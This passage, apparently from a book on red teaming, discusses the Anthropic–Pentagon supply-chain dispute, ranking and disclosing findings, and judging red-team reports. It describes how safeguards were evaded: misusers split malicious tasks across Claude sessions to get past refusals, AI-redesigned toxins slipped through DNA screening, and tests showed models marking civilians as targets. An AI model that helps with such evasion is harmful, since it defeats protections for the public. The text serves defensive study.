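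*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains how much the decision depends on the meaning of two verbs. The majority read "manipulate" as controlling something skilfully and "deny" as declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier does both by openly enforcing a limit in its contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a list beginning with "sabotage" refers to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She added that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

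The concern about future versions is technically sound. A model can pass every test and still have a rare fault, and a developer who wanted to hide one would tie it to an input that testers were unlikely to try. But the same concern applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude is in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. Anthropic differed from other developers in that it had refused a term and said so in public, and the courts disagreed about which of these had led to the designation.

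Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's order blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves Anthropic outside the Pentagon's supply chain. *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Michael had insisted in early September that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk".

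On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a win might come too late to have much effect on which models the Pentagon uses. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing in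 September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

### What other companies accepted

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because other suppliers had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose", which as worded is not limited to defence. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that later reached the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the customer, so his assessment is not independent.

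A clause that permits any lawful use changes who interprets the limits. Under Anthropic's terms, a company that suspected a forbidden use could cite a sentence in the contract, but with a lawful-use clause it has to show that the law forbids the use, and the department's lawyers will already have concluded that it does not. The limits also change with the law, so the supplier agrees in advance to any new kind of surveillance that Congress permits and gains a new limit without negotiating if Congress bans one.

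A company can sign such a clause, promising the army every lawful use, and still supply a model that refuses to mark a soldier in a picture. When US officials announced the move away from Anthropic, they described versions of leading models tuned for military use, and tuning is one way to remove such refusals. But developers will keep training new versions, and if a new version refuses more often than the last, the D.C. Circuit's definition might cover its developer too, despite the signed clause.

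### The case for the government and the case for the company

The government's first argument is about democratic authority. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives". If every supplier set its own limits, an officer using eight models in one operation might have to follow eight sets of rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

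Two episodes gave some grounds for this worry. Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department could have an exception to a red line if it telephoned them for permission in real time. An officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for that permission. Then, after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it or had sought any say in operations beyond the two limits. An offer to relax a limit by telephone is also weak evidence that Anthropic wanted to direct operations.

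The government also argues that the law already sets the limits. But part of the "law" on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". In Anthropic's own tests, for example, a model linked social media accounts much faster than a person could read them. Legislators had little reason to forbid an agency from reading everyone's posts when no agency had enough staff to do it. The government can answer that Congress, not a company, should close such gaps. But Congress can do that whatever Anthropic's contract allows, and until it does, uses that fall into those gaps remain lawful.

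On autonomous weapons, Anthropic argued mainly from its knowledge of its own product. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations. The later Vals AI tests give this argument some support. Models often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers as targets, although the tests did not measure accuracy. But a better model might remove the objection, and the department can also say that it tests models itself and will decide what is reliable enough.

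Anthropic weakened this argument by also saying that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". If reliability were the only obstacle, the two sides could agree on a test and a pass mark, and accept the result. But a test cannot settle whether a government should watch its whole population, and an accurate surveillance system may be more worrying than an unreliable one.

Anthropic's best argument against the designation is that a company should be free to choose its customers. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said that the government could simply not buy Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied in effect that Claude would then remain in contractors' systems, and that Hegseth need not examine every contractor's use of it. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules can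 exclude subcontractors too, and that Michael's memo had not raised the problem of contractors using Claude. Even if Anthropic is right that the government should not punish a refusal, the company may still have refused the wrong things.

### Red lines and the school at Minab

Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey, who both write about military AI, argue that the red lines set a low bar because they leave out decision-support systems. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, in which no person makes the decision, but not systems whose targets an officer approves, however hurriedly. Armies already use such systems on a large scale, so a dispute about fully autonomous weapons can leave the more common practice unexamined.

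This criticism is hard to test against the American strike on the school at Minab in Iran, because much about the strike remains uncertain. It took place on 28 February, the first day of the war and the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. About 120 children died, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The phase-out of Claude had barely begun, so it may still have been in use.

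Press reports citing US officials give the causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek also reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. By late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

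Claude's role is even less certain. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but that does not establish that anyone used Claude to select or check this target. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. His not knowing is consistent with the evidence in California, where Anthropic showed that it can't see what the department asks its models. The Vals AI tests, in which Claude Opus 5.5 often marked the school, can't show what part Claude played either, because the testers ran them months after the strike, with their own images and instructions.

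The pace of the strikes suggests rushed checks but proves little about any one strike. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single team checking them all that day could hardly have checked any properly. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners may have approved many of the targets weeks earlier. Investigators would need to know who checked the school, when they did so, and how old the pictures were.

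Shoker and Dorsey's criticism holds whether or not Claude was involved in the strike, because it concerns what the red lines cover. If Claude put the school on a target list and an officer approved it, Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have applied, since a person made the decision. If Claude had no part in the strike, we can learn nothing about Claude from Minab, but the ban would still not cover future strikes in which an officer approves a target that Claude listed.

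It is harder to say what a higher bar should look like. A ban on all decision support would also exclude software that warns an officer about a playground in the picture. And if outdated intelligence was the cause, a person working with paper maps might have made the same mistake. Conditions on use seem more promising than a ban. A supplier could require pictures no older than a set number of days, a second source for every target, or a minimum time for review. A red team can test whether officers meet such conditions more easily than it can test whether a human was "in control". But the supplier must be able to check that the customer keeps to them, and Anthropic could not have done so.

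### Who accepts a finding, and who can act on it

Anthropic won in California partly by proving that it could not reach a deployed model and so could not sabotage an operation. For the same reason, it could not block a forbidden use, and because it could not see what users asked, it might never have learned of one. The red lines were promises in a contract that depended on the customer's willingness to keep them, and when the Pentagon no longer accepted them, Anthropic could only withdraw.

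Both courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Neither ruled on whether Claude is fit to direct a weapon or whether mass surveillance is misuse. A red team could have documented every way Claude fails as an autonomous weapon without answering the question before the courts. Hegseth had even called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but the department disputed the company's right to act on them.

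A red team's finding binds only people who accept the standard behind it, and it changes something only if one of them has the power to act. For the rescue company's team, this power differs from one finding to the next. The ministry's officers will accept that the detector misses people under roofs, because it matters to their work, and they can change how they count civilians. The company's rule against choosing targets does not bind them in this way. The company can enforce the rule by refusing the sale, but after delivery it would need to know how the army uses the software and be able to stop misuse. Human rights law binds the government whether or not officials like the finding on protesters, but a court can apply the law only if somebody discovers that protesters are being tracked and brings a case.

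The company could keep some power after delivery through the licences that expire unless the customer passes an inspection, or through a lock on search areas that only the company can change. The ministry will object to both for the reason Michael gave, that a supplier could switch off a tool the ministry's soldiers depend on. One compromise is to let the ministry control the lock while an inspector whom both sides trust reads the record of its use. The ministry could then keep working during an emergency. The company could not prevent a breach, but it would learn of one in time to refuse the next version. The team should raise this before the company signs, and write beside each finding who accepts its standard, who can act on it, and until when.

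## From findings to decisions: ranking, fixing, disclosing and dissenting

The rescue company's red team has more findings than the board can deal with in one meeting. The detector misses people under roofs, an opposing army might fool it with dummies, and some dispatchers will register a search area for a caller who claims to be a police officer. The board has to decide which finding to deal with first, what to do about each and whom to tell.

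### What a risk matrix hides

Organisations commonly rank findings by likelihood and severity. If a team can estimate both, it can multiply them to get the expected harm, the average harm over many repetitions of the same situation. Often the estimates are too rough for that, so the team sorts each finding into broad bands and reads a colour off a risk matrix. This invented one covers harm within three years:

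| Chance | Up to 10 people killed or injured | 11 to 100 | More than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 10 to 50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Below 10% | Green | Green | Yellow |

Suppose the ministry used the detector to choose targets, and the team had two findings (all the numbers are invented). The first is that an opposing army could place dummies beside a crowded shelter so that the ministry's officers shell it. The team estimates a 12 per cent chance of this, with 120 people harmed. The second is that officers could mistake the number of marks for the number of people present and shell huts full of civilians. The team estimates a 45 per cent chance of this, with 90 people harmed.

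The dummies get a red cell and the huts a yellow one, so the board would discuss the dummies first. But the expected harm is 0.12 × 120 = 14.4 people for the dummies and 0.45 × 90 = 40.5 for the huts, nearly three times as much. The colours give the wrong order because the dummies fall just above two of the dividing lines and the huts fall just below two.

One cell can also cover very different risks. An 11 per cent chance of harm to 11 people and a 49 per cent chance of harm to 100 are both yellow, although the expected harm is about 40 times greater for the second. A team can even change a finding's colour by how it writes it up. If it reported the shelter as two shelters with 60 people each, the board would see two yellow findings instead of a red one.

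A matrix does fit on one page, and anyone on the board can question where a finding sits. The board may also have a good reason to start with the dummies, for example if it thinks that 120 casualties in a single strike are worse than the same number spread over several. It should then state that reason rather than rely on the colours. The team can help by writing its estimates and their ranges beside each colour, because in this example a threefold error in either estimate could reverse the order.

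It is sometimes better to fix a smaller risk first, because the available fix would prevent more harm. Suppose a rule requiring a second source for every target would prevent all the harm from dummies, while a warning on the screen would prevent a quarter of the harm in the huts. The rule would spare 14.4 people on average and the warning about 10. If the board could do only one this year, it should choose the rule.

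### Choosing what to do, and signing for the rest

The surest response to a finding is to stop the use that causes it. The board can do this for both kinds of shelling by keeping its rule against choosing targets, as long as the ministry respects the rule. A redesign would make the rule harder to break. For instance, the company could send marks only to rescue teams' handsets, so that an artillery officer would not see them. It could also license the detector only to the ministry's mountain rescue unit.

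A safeguard leaves the capability in place and makes it harder to misuse. Sellers tend to like safeguards because they can keep both the product and the customer. But each safeguard needs its own test, and some residual risk usually remains, which someone must accept or reject.

The attack tree for tracking protesters shows the risk such a person would be accepting. With inspections, the route through the ministry has a 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 chance of success. The police might also buy a copy from a reseller (0.10) or ask the rescue service to fly over a demonstration (0.30). Suppose that requiring a second dispatcher's confirmation cuts the chance of the rescue service route to 0.10. If the routes are independent, the chance that the police use at least one of them is 1 − 0.955 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 23 per cent. If the company turned the ministry down, the chance would still be 1 − 0.90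 × 0.90, or 19 per cent.

The sale therefore adds about 4 percentage points to the existing risk of 19, bringing the total to 23. The board needs to see both the increase and the total, because the company also made the copies behind the other 19 points. Directors who saw only the increase would think the company's product fairly harmless, while the total alone would lead them to blame the sale for too much.

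A named official should sign for the residual risk. An official who knows that investigators may later question the decision has a reason to read the evidence first, whereas each member of a committee can assume that someone else has read it. The official must have the power to refuse, or the signature only moves the blame to a junior manager. The signature should also expire, so that somebody looks at the risk again. The official can't consent on behalf of the protesters, who bear the risk and will probably never see the document.

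### Deciding who should know

Before a team discloses a finding, it should work out who needs it to repair the flaw or protect themselves, and who could exploit it. The rescue company's engineers needed to know where the lock on search areas failed, but an officer could have used the same information to get round it. The team therefore told the engineers first, and should wait until customers have the repair before telling anyone else where the lock failed.

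A much larger case began in October 2023. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests to stop people from buying the genes for dangerous toxins or viruses. While preparing for a workshop, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign a harmful protein so that the screening software missed it. Two large suppliers agreed to check a first batch of altered sequences, based on a single toxin, and almost all of them passed the screening.

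Horvitz and Wittmann first showed their results to a few trusted people, some of them in government. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the major screening programs had a fix within a week or two. The researchers then formed a wider team and extended the test to 72 harmful proteins, to make sure the fix worked for more than one toxin. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that there were about 76,000 altered versions. The team told the rest of the industry in about July 2024, through a consortium of more than 40 companies and organisations, and by then could offer improved software.

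Detection before the repair varied widely between programs. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one program flagged only about 23 per cent of the altered versions, and that the average after most vendors had upgraded was 72 per cent. The gap between these figures does not measure the improvement, because the first is for a single program and the second is an average. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) gives an average of 97 per cent after the repair, but only for the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original protein. Missing a version that does nothing is harmless, so the 97 per cent is more relevant to safety, provided the predictions are right. Nobody made any of the proteins to test those predictions. A microbiologist told Michigan Public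 (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025) that making them might breach the treaties against biological weapons.

Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and two years, far longer than the repair. Some experts told the team never to share such information, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. The team's first submission to *Science* was too vague for others to reproduce the work, and the journal rejected it. The version published in October 2025 contains more detail, but the most sensitive data and software are available only on application. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate need for them. It sorts the material into three tiers by how much it might help someone do harm. It gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can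 contest.

To decide what belonged in those tiers, the team asked how much easier each item would make an attack, beyond what was already public. This test of uplift let the team release more than it had at first. The drug-discovery company that turned its software towards poisons had to decide alone what to leave out. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* also gives the team's argument that someone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be worth including. That is a sensible test of skill, but it doesn't show that the person means well.

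Another drawback of the long private phase is that suppliers outside the original circle may have unknowingly kept using weak software for about nine months. That was easier to justify because attacks of this kind seem to be very rare. Michigan Public reports that Twist Bioscience, one of the two suppliers that ran the first check, had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. But a supplier can only refer the orders that its screening catches. Ticong also notes that some DNA suppliers don't screen at all, so warnings about screening software won't help there.

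The same people have since had more practice. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that screening programs often share flaws because they rely on the same biology and public data. A careless warning about one program may therefore expose the others. An industry consortium now has agreements for sharing such findings and is setting up a permanent group to handle them. Private warnings are useful here because everyone in that group wants the screening to work. A private warning would be much less useful if the rescue company's team learned that the ministry intended to track protesters, because the ministry would be committing the misuse it was being asked to stop.

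### Building a safeguard from secrets

Anthropic wanted to detect users who sought Claude's help with nuclear weapons, but much of the information it would need to recognise them is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has that information. But it could not read users' conversations because Anthropic has to protect their data.

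NNSA staff spent about a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier. To test the classifier, Anthropic wrote artificial requests based on examples from the agency, and the agency checked whether they had been labelled correctly. There were more than 300 requests, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, which means 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

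These figures also show what share of the test requests were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful request, so the 5.2 per cent of harmful requests that were missed must equal 3.8 per cent of all requests. About 73 per cent of the requests were therefore harmful, and only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false alarm rate could be almost 4 per cent.

In real use, nearly every conversation about nuclear matters is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate could mean that most flags are wrong, as with the automatic grading of test runs. After Anthropic began using the classifier on part of its traffic, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier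 also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

Neither side can check the whole safeguard. Anthropic can't tell whether the agency left out a warning sign because it was too secret to share, and the agency can't look for harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Still, each side contributed something the other could not have produced. The rescue company and the ministry could work similarly. The ministry won't hand over its targeting procedures and the company shouldn't hand over pictures of injured climbers, but they could agree on a set of staged pictures and the right response to each.

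### When the team is overruled

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members travelled to airports and tried to get dummy bombs and weapons past security. Local inspectors ran tests too, but they put the dummy bomb where an X-ray operator could easily see it, partly to be fair to the airlines. The red team hid it, as a terrorist would. Bogdan Dzakovic, who joined the team in 1995, recalls in *The Paul Revere Forum* that in 1998 it got guns and bombs through checkpoints at least 85 per cent of the time in most cases.

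Members of the team tried to get someone to act. The Village Voice reports that Dzakovic bypassed his supervisors and wrote to the head of the FAA, but got no answer. By his account in AviationPros' *Ex-Employee Says FAA Warned before 9/11*, he and others also approached members of Congress, congressional auditors and the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who investigates the department from within but independently of its programmes.

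After the attacks of September 2001, Dzakovic took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees. He alleged that managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. If the Office finds a complaint likely enough to be true, it can require the department concerned to investigate and reply. The department gave the investigation to its inspector general, and the Office sent the results to the President in March 2003 (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2003).

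The inspector general confirmed that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, creating a "substantial and specific danger to public safety", but did not find a deliberate cover-up. The team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, but retesting was not part of its job, and headquarters did not track whether anyone corrected the problems. Headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines but did not routinely show them to the local offices that were supposed to follow up.

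The two sides saw a 1996 test at Frankfurt differently. The screeners missed all of the first 13 dummy bombs. The FAA paused the test for a few months to let the airlines improve, the screeners missed another 18, and the FAA ended the test. Dzakovic saw this as part of the cover-up. The inspector general found that the FAA had expected poor results and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. A regional manager had also used X-ray pictures from the test to train screeners and had met German officials about improvements, but nobody had told the red team.

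Some of what the members took for suppression may therefore have been action they never heard about. This does not excuse an August 1999 order to warn local FAA managers before testing bomb-detection machines. The team's manager said the warnings saved money, because the team often arrived to find machines out of service. But the Los Angeles Times' *Bag Scanning System Called Easily Foiled* quotes Dzakovic as saying that detection rose to 100 per cent on the next two trips and fell back once he stopped giving notice. If he is right, the warnings made the tests useless, whatever the motive.

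Admiral James Loy, replying for the department, told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel that the old system had sent reports to headquarters "that were never acted upon". His account was harsher than that of the inspector general, who had found evidence of some letters and fines. However, Loy did not identify the managers responsible or explain how the department had held them to account, and the Special Counsel, Elaine Kaplan, judged that part of the reply unreasonable. If an official had signed for each risk that the FAA left in place, it would have been easy to identify who was responsible.

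This does not prove that the FAA could have prevented the attacks by listening to its red team. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, the commission investigating the attacks found that aviation officials had considered suicide hijackings by 1998, thought them unlikely and focused on explosives. Better bomb detection might not have stopped the hijackers.

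A member whose team is overruled can start with a recorded dissent, a written disagreement that goes to the decision-makers unedited. It doesn't reduce trust in the team and it shows later readers what the organisation knew, but the board can ignore it. An inspector general has more power, including access to secret documents. The aviation team's members say they made no progress with their inspector general before the attacks, yet the same office investigated in detail once the Special Counsel had required the department to reply. A member most needs a channel whose recipient has a duty to answer.

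American law bars federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It does not protect employees who tell the public things that a statute or a classification order keeps secret. The protection can also be hard to enforce. Dzakovic said that his new employer, the Transportation Security Administration, gave him make-work after his disclosure, and his complaint of retaliation was still open in March 2003.

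A recent case at the FAA went better. An employee reported that the agency had too few staff to review the medical fitness of pilots and air traffic controllers. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2026) told the President that the agency's own investigation had not substantiated the allegations. But the FAA increased the reviewing staff by 40 per cent, and the Office of Special Counsel recommended the employee for a monetary award (Government Executive, *FAA surges medical staff after whistleblower alleges issues with certifying pilots*, 2026).

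The rescue company's testers are not federal employees, so their protection depends on their contracts and their country's law. Under their charter, members must keep findings confidential "unless the law requires them to speak", but whistleblower laws usually permit disclosure without requiring it. The clause should exempt any disclosure that the law requires or protects.

Resignation makes sense when doing the remaining work would be wrong. It is a weaker way to change a decision, because the person with the most doubts leaves the organisation and no longer has access to the evidence.

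The last option is to go to the press without authority. The Defense Science Board warned that leaks destroy decision-makers' confidence in a red team. The next sponsor may then withhold documents or appoint no team at all, which harms people who had nothing to do with the leak. Terrorists as well as passengers can also read a newspaper story about how often airport screeners miss bombs. But Dzakovic (2003), in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, told the commission on the attacks that secrecy itself endangers the public when it "sustains vulnerability".

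Both concerns are real, and a team member can respect both by first using every channel where someone is required to respond. If those fail and the danger is grave, the case for telling the public is strongest when people can use the information to protect themselves or press for a fix. Even then, the member should describe how serious the danger is but leave out how to exploit it. Sponsors can make leaks less likely by telling the team what happened to its findings, as the FAA failed to do after Frankfurt.

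### The board's decision on the detector

The rescue company's board could record its decision in one paragraph (the name and all the numbers are invented):

> The company will license the detector to the ministry's mountain rescue unit for finding injured people, and to no other part of the ministry. The rule against helping to choose targets stands, and only rescuers' handsets will show marks. The licence ends after 12 months unless an inspector whom both sides accept has read the search log and found no breach. The ministry's copy will show nothing where the drone cannot determine its position. Because that restriction made the detector miss 14 of every 100 adults in the winter trial, two dispatchers acting together may lift it in the rescue service's copy. The red team will test this exception, and telephone the second dispatchers, before the company delivers anything. The board estimates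 a 23 per cent chance that police will use the detector to track protesters within three years, including about 4 percentage points added by this sale. Ruth Amsler, director of operations, accepts that risk until 1 June next year and may suspend the licence without asking the board. The aid worker on the red team opposes any sale to the ministry, and the board attaches the aid worker's reasons in full. The company will tell all customers now that the detector misses people under roofs, but will not say where the lock failed until every customer has the repair.

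## Judging whether a red team did its job

A rescue service in a neighbouring country also wants to buy the detector, so the company sends it the red team's report. The buyer did not see the tests and can't repeat most of them, so it has to judge from the report alone what the team examined, how hard the team looked and how much the team probably missed.

### What the report has to state

Red teams have no agreed form for their reports. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises on AI systems, among them early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one team released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues therefore drew up questions that a red team should answer before, during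 and after its work. Most of them fit into seven rows, applied here to the detector with invented details:

| What to state | The detector team's entry | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4, with the lock on search areas; use by rescuers, soldiers and police | The buyer may get version 5 |
| Access | Software, trial results and draft contract; the ministry withheld its targeting procedures | The team could only guess how officers would use the marks |
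| Time and people | Five members, six weeks | An attacker may have longer |
| Standards | Law of armed conflict, human rights law, the ministry's code, the company's rules | The buyer's country may have other rules |
| Methods | 300 ordinary flights, 20 with a poor satellite signal, ten telephone calls | A clean result means little without the number of attempts |
| Failures to find, and gaps | No marks on the 300 ordinary flights; no flights at night | The buyer may fly mostly at night |
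| Fixes and retests | Lock changed, no marks on 20 repeat flights; second dispatcher not yet tested | A fix that nobody has retested is only a promise |

Negative results are easy to leave out because they make dull reading. Without them, the buyer can't tell whether the team tested night flights and found nothing wrong or never tested them. Feffer and colleagues want teams to name any important risks they knowingly left untested.

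The time available affects what a team finds. Two of the six exercises ran for six or seven months before the model's release, whereas crowd testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers short of time kept attacking the same kind of weakness because it gave quick results. A long list of similar failures may therefore mean that the testers were rushed, and other parts of the system may be no safer.

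Many teams condense their results into an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* that readers generally should not compare these rates across systems, settings or times. For example, the detector's original lock failed on none of the 300 ordinary flights and on six of the 20 with a poor signal, an overall rate of about 2 per cent. If the team had made 160 flights of each kind and the lock had failed at the same rate on each kind, the overall rate would have been 15 per cent. A buyer who compared these two figures would think the lock had got much worse.

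### Estimating what nobody found

A second team can help the buyer estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the company hires two teams that work separately on the same version of the detector (all the numbers are invented). The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the flaws that exist, the total is 30 / 0.30, or 100. The same calculation in one step is:

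40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so they missed about 42 of the estimated 100. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold. With an overlap of only 12, a 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 65 to 129, so the teams may have missed as few as seven flaws or as many as 71. The estimate also depends on someone judging when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. If that person overlooks four of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

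The main assumption is that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than one it missed. This assumption fails when the teams think alike. Suppose both work from the same published list of attacks, and 24 flaws are found by both teams instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 flaws between them, so the buyer would conclude that only about four remain. But the large overlap mainly shows that both teams looked in the same places.

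The estimate can also be too low when both teams overlook the same kind of flaw, even if their lists overlap by a plausible amount. Suppose the detector has 100 flaws in its software and another 100 in the way people order, lend and supervise it. If both teams consist of software engineers who never ask about the second kind, their lists could still have 40 and 30 entries with 12 in common, and the formula would still give 100. The teams would have missed 142 flaws, but the estimate would imply that they had missed only 42. If the teams divide the work between them, their overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

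AI testers seem to have a lot in common. All 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming language models. Ten reused collections of test requests. Some of them complained that these collections contain many versions of the same request, so two teams using the same collection will probably find many of the same flaws. A buyer should treat the two-team estimate as a minimum unless the teams had different training, used different sources and had no contact until both had handed in their lists of flaws.

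### Planting flaws for the team to find

A sponsor with only one team can plant some flaws and count how many the team finds. Suppose an engineer outside the team puts 20 faults into a test copy of the detector and keeps the list secret. The team finds 15 of them, along with 45 real flaws (these numbers are also invented). If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the team found about 75 per cent of the real ones too, so there are about 60 real flaws and the team missed about 15. But 20 planted faults are too few for a precise estimate. The true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent, so there could be between 49 and 88 real flaws.

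The result depends on how well the engineer hides the faults. If they are as obvious as the airport inspectors' dummy bombs, the red team will look better than it is. It is better to copy faults that testers missed in older versions of the product. The engineer must also remove every planted fault afterwards, and a second person should check that none has reached a customer's copy.

A sponsor can also test a team's search for misuse by planting a problem for it to find. The chief executive could add a sentence to the draft contract that lets the ministry lend its copy of the software to other departments. A team that examines only the software would miss the change, even though in the attack tree such a loan was the first step towards tracking protesters. But a sponsor can plant only what somebody has already thought of.

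### Comparing predicted misuse with recorded misuse

A threat model is a set of predictions, so a buyer can compare an old one with what people have since done. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its Claude models is one source for this comparison. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Several of the surveillance cases involved far fewer people than such work used to need. One consultant, who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system could produce a file on any phone number without a court order, which Malian law requires for some of the records. In another case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants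 on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

Anthropic also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket. Its test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. In Russia, a team that was probably freelance designed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. One of the Chinese users built software to plan attacks on air defences, and its default scenario used targets in Taiwan. Of the other users, one was buying goods for Russian customers and another was collecting information on foreign weapons, and neither case involved weapons software.

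The rescue company's threat model would miss some of this. Its five rows cover people who use a finished detector, such as soldiers, police officers and a landowner's guards, but not a contractor who wants the code as one component of a foreign government's surveillance system. The Malian case is a good reason to add a row for such contractors.

These cases also suggest checking whether a report's methods included tests of harmful tasks split across several requests. Several groups split their work across many sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into small pieces. Yet 19 of the 22 practitioners in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues tested only single requests. A team that does the same could report a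 high refusal rate and still miss this method.

Suppose a team predicted 12 kinds of misuse, and a year later the records show eight kinds. If five of those were on the team's list, it predicted about 63 per cent of the recorded kinds. The other seven predictions are harder to score. Perhaps nobody tried those uses, the safeguards stopped them, or they happened and nobody noticed.

Records of misuse also have gaps. A company finds mostly what its monitors look for, and if the same people wrote the threat model and designed the monitoring, they may have overlooked the same things in both. Some misuse also happens where the company can't see it. Anthropic could close the Malian consultant's account, but the finished system is still in use in Mali, running on other models. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

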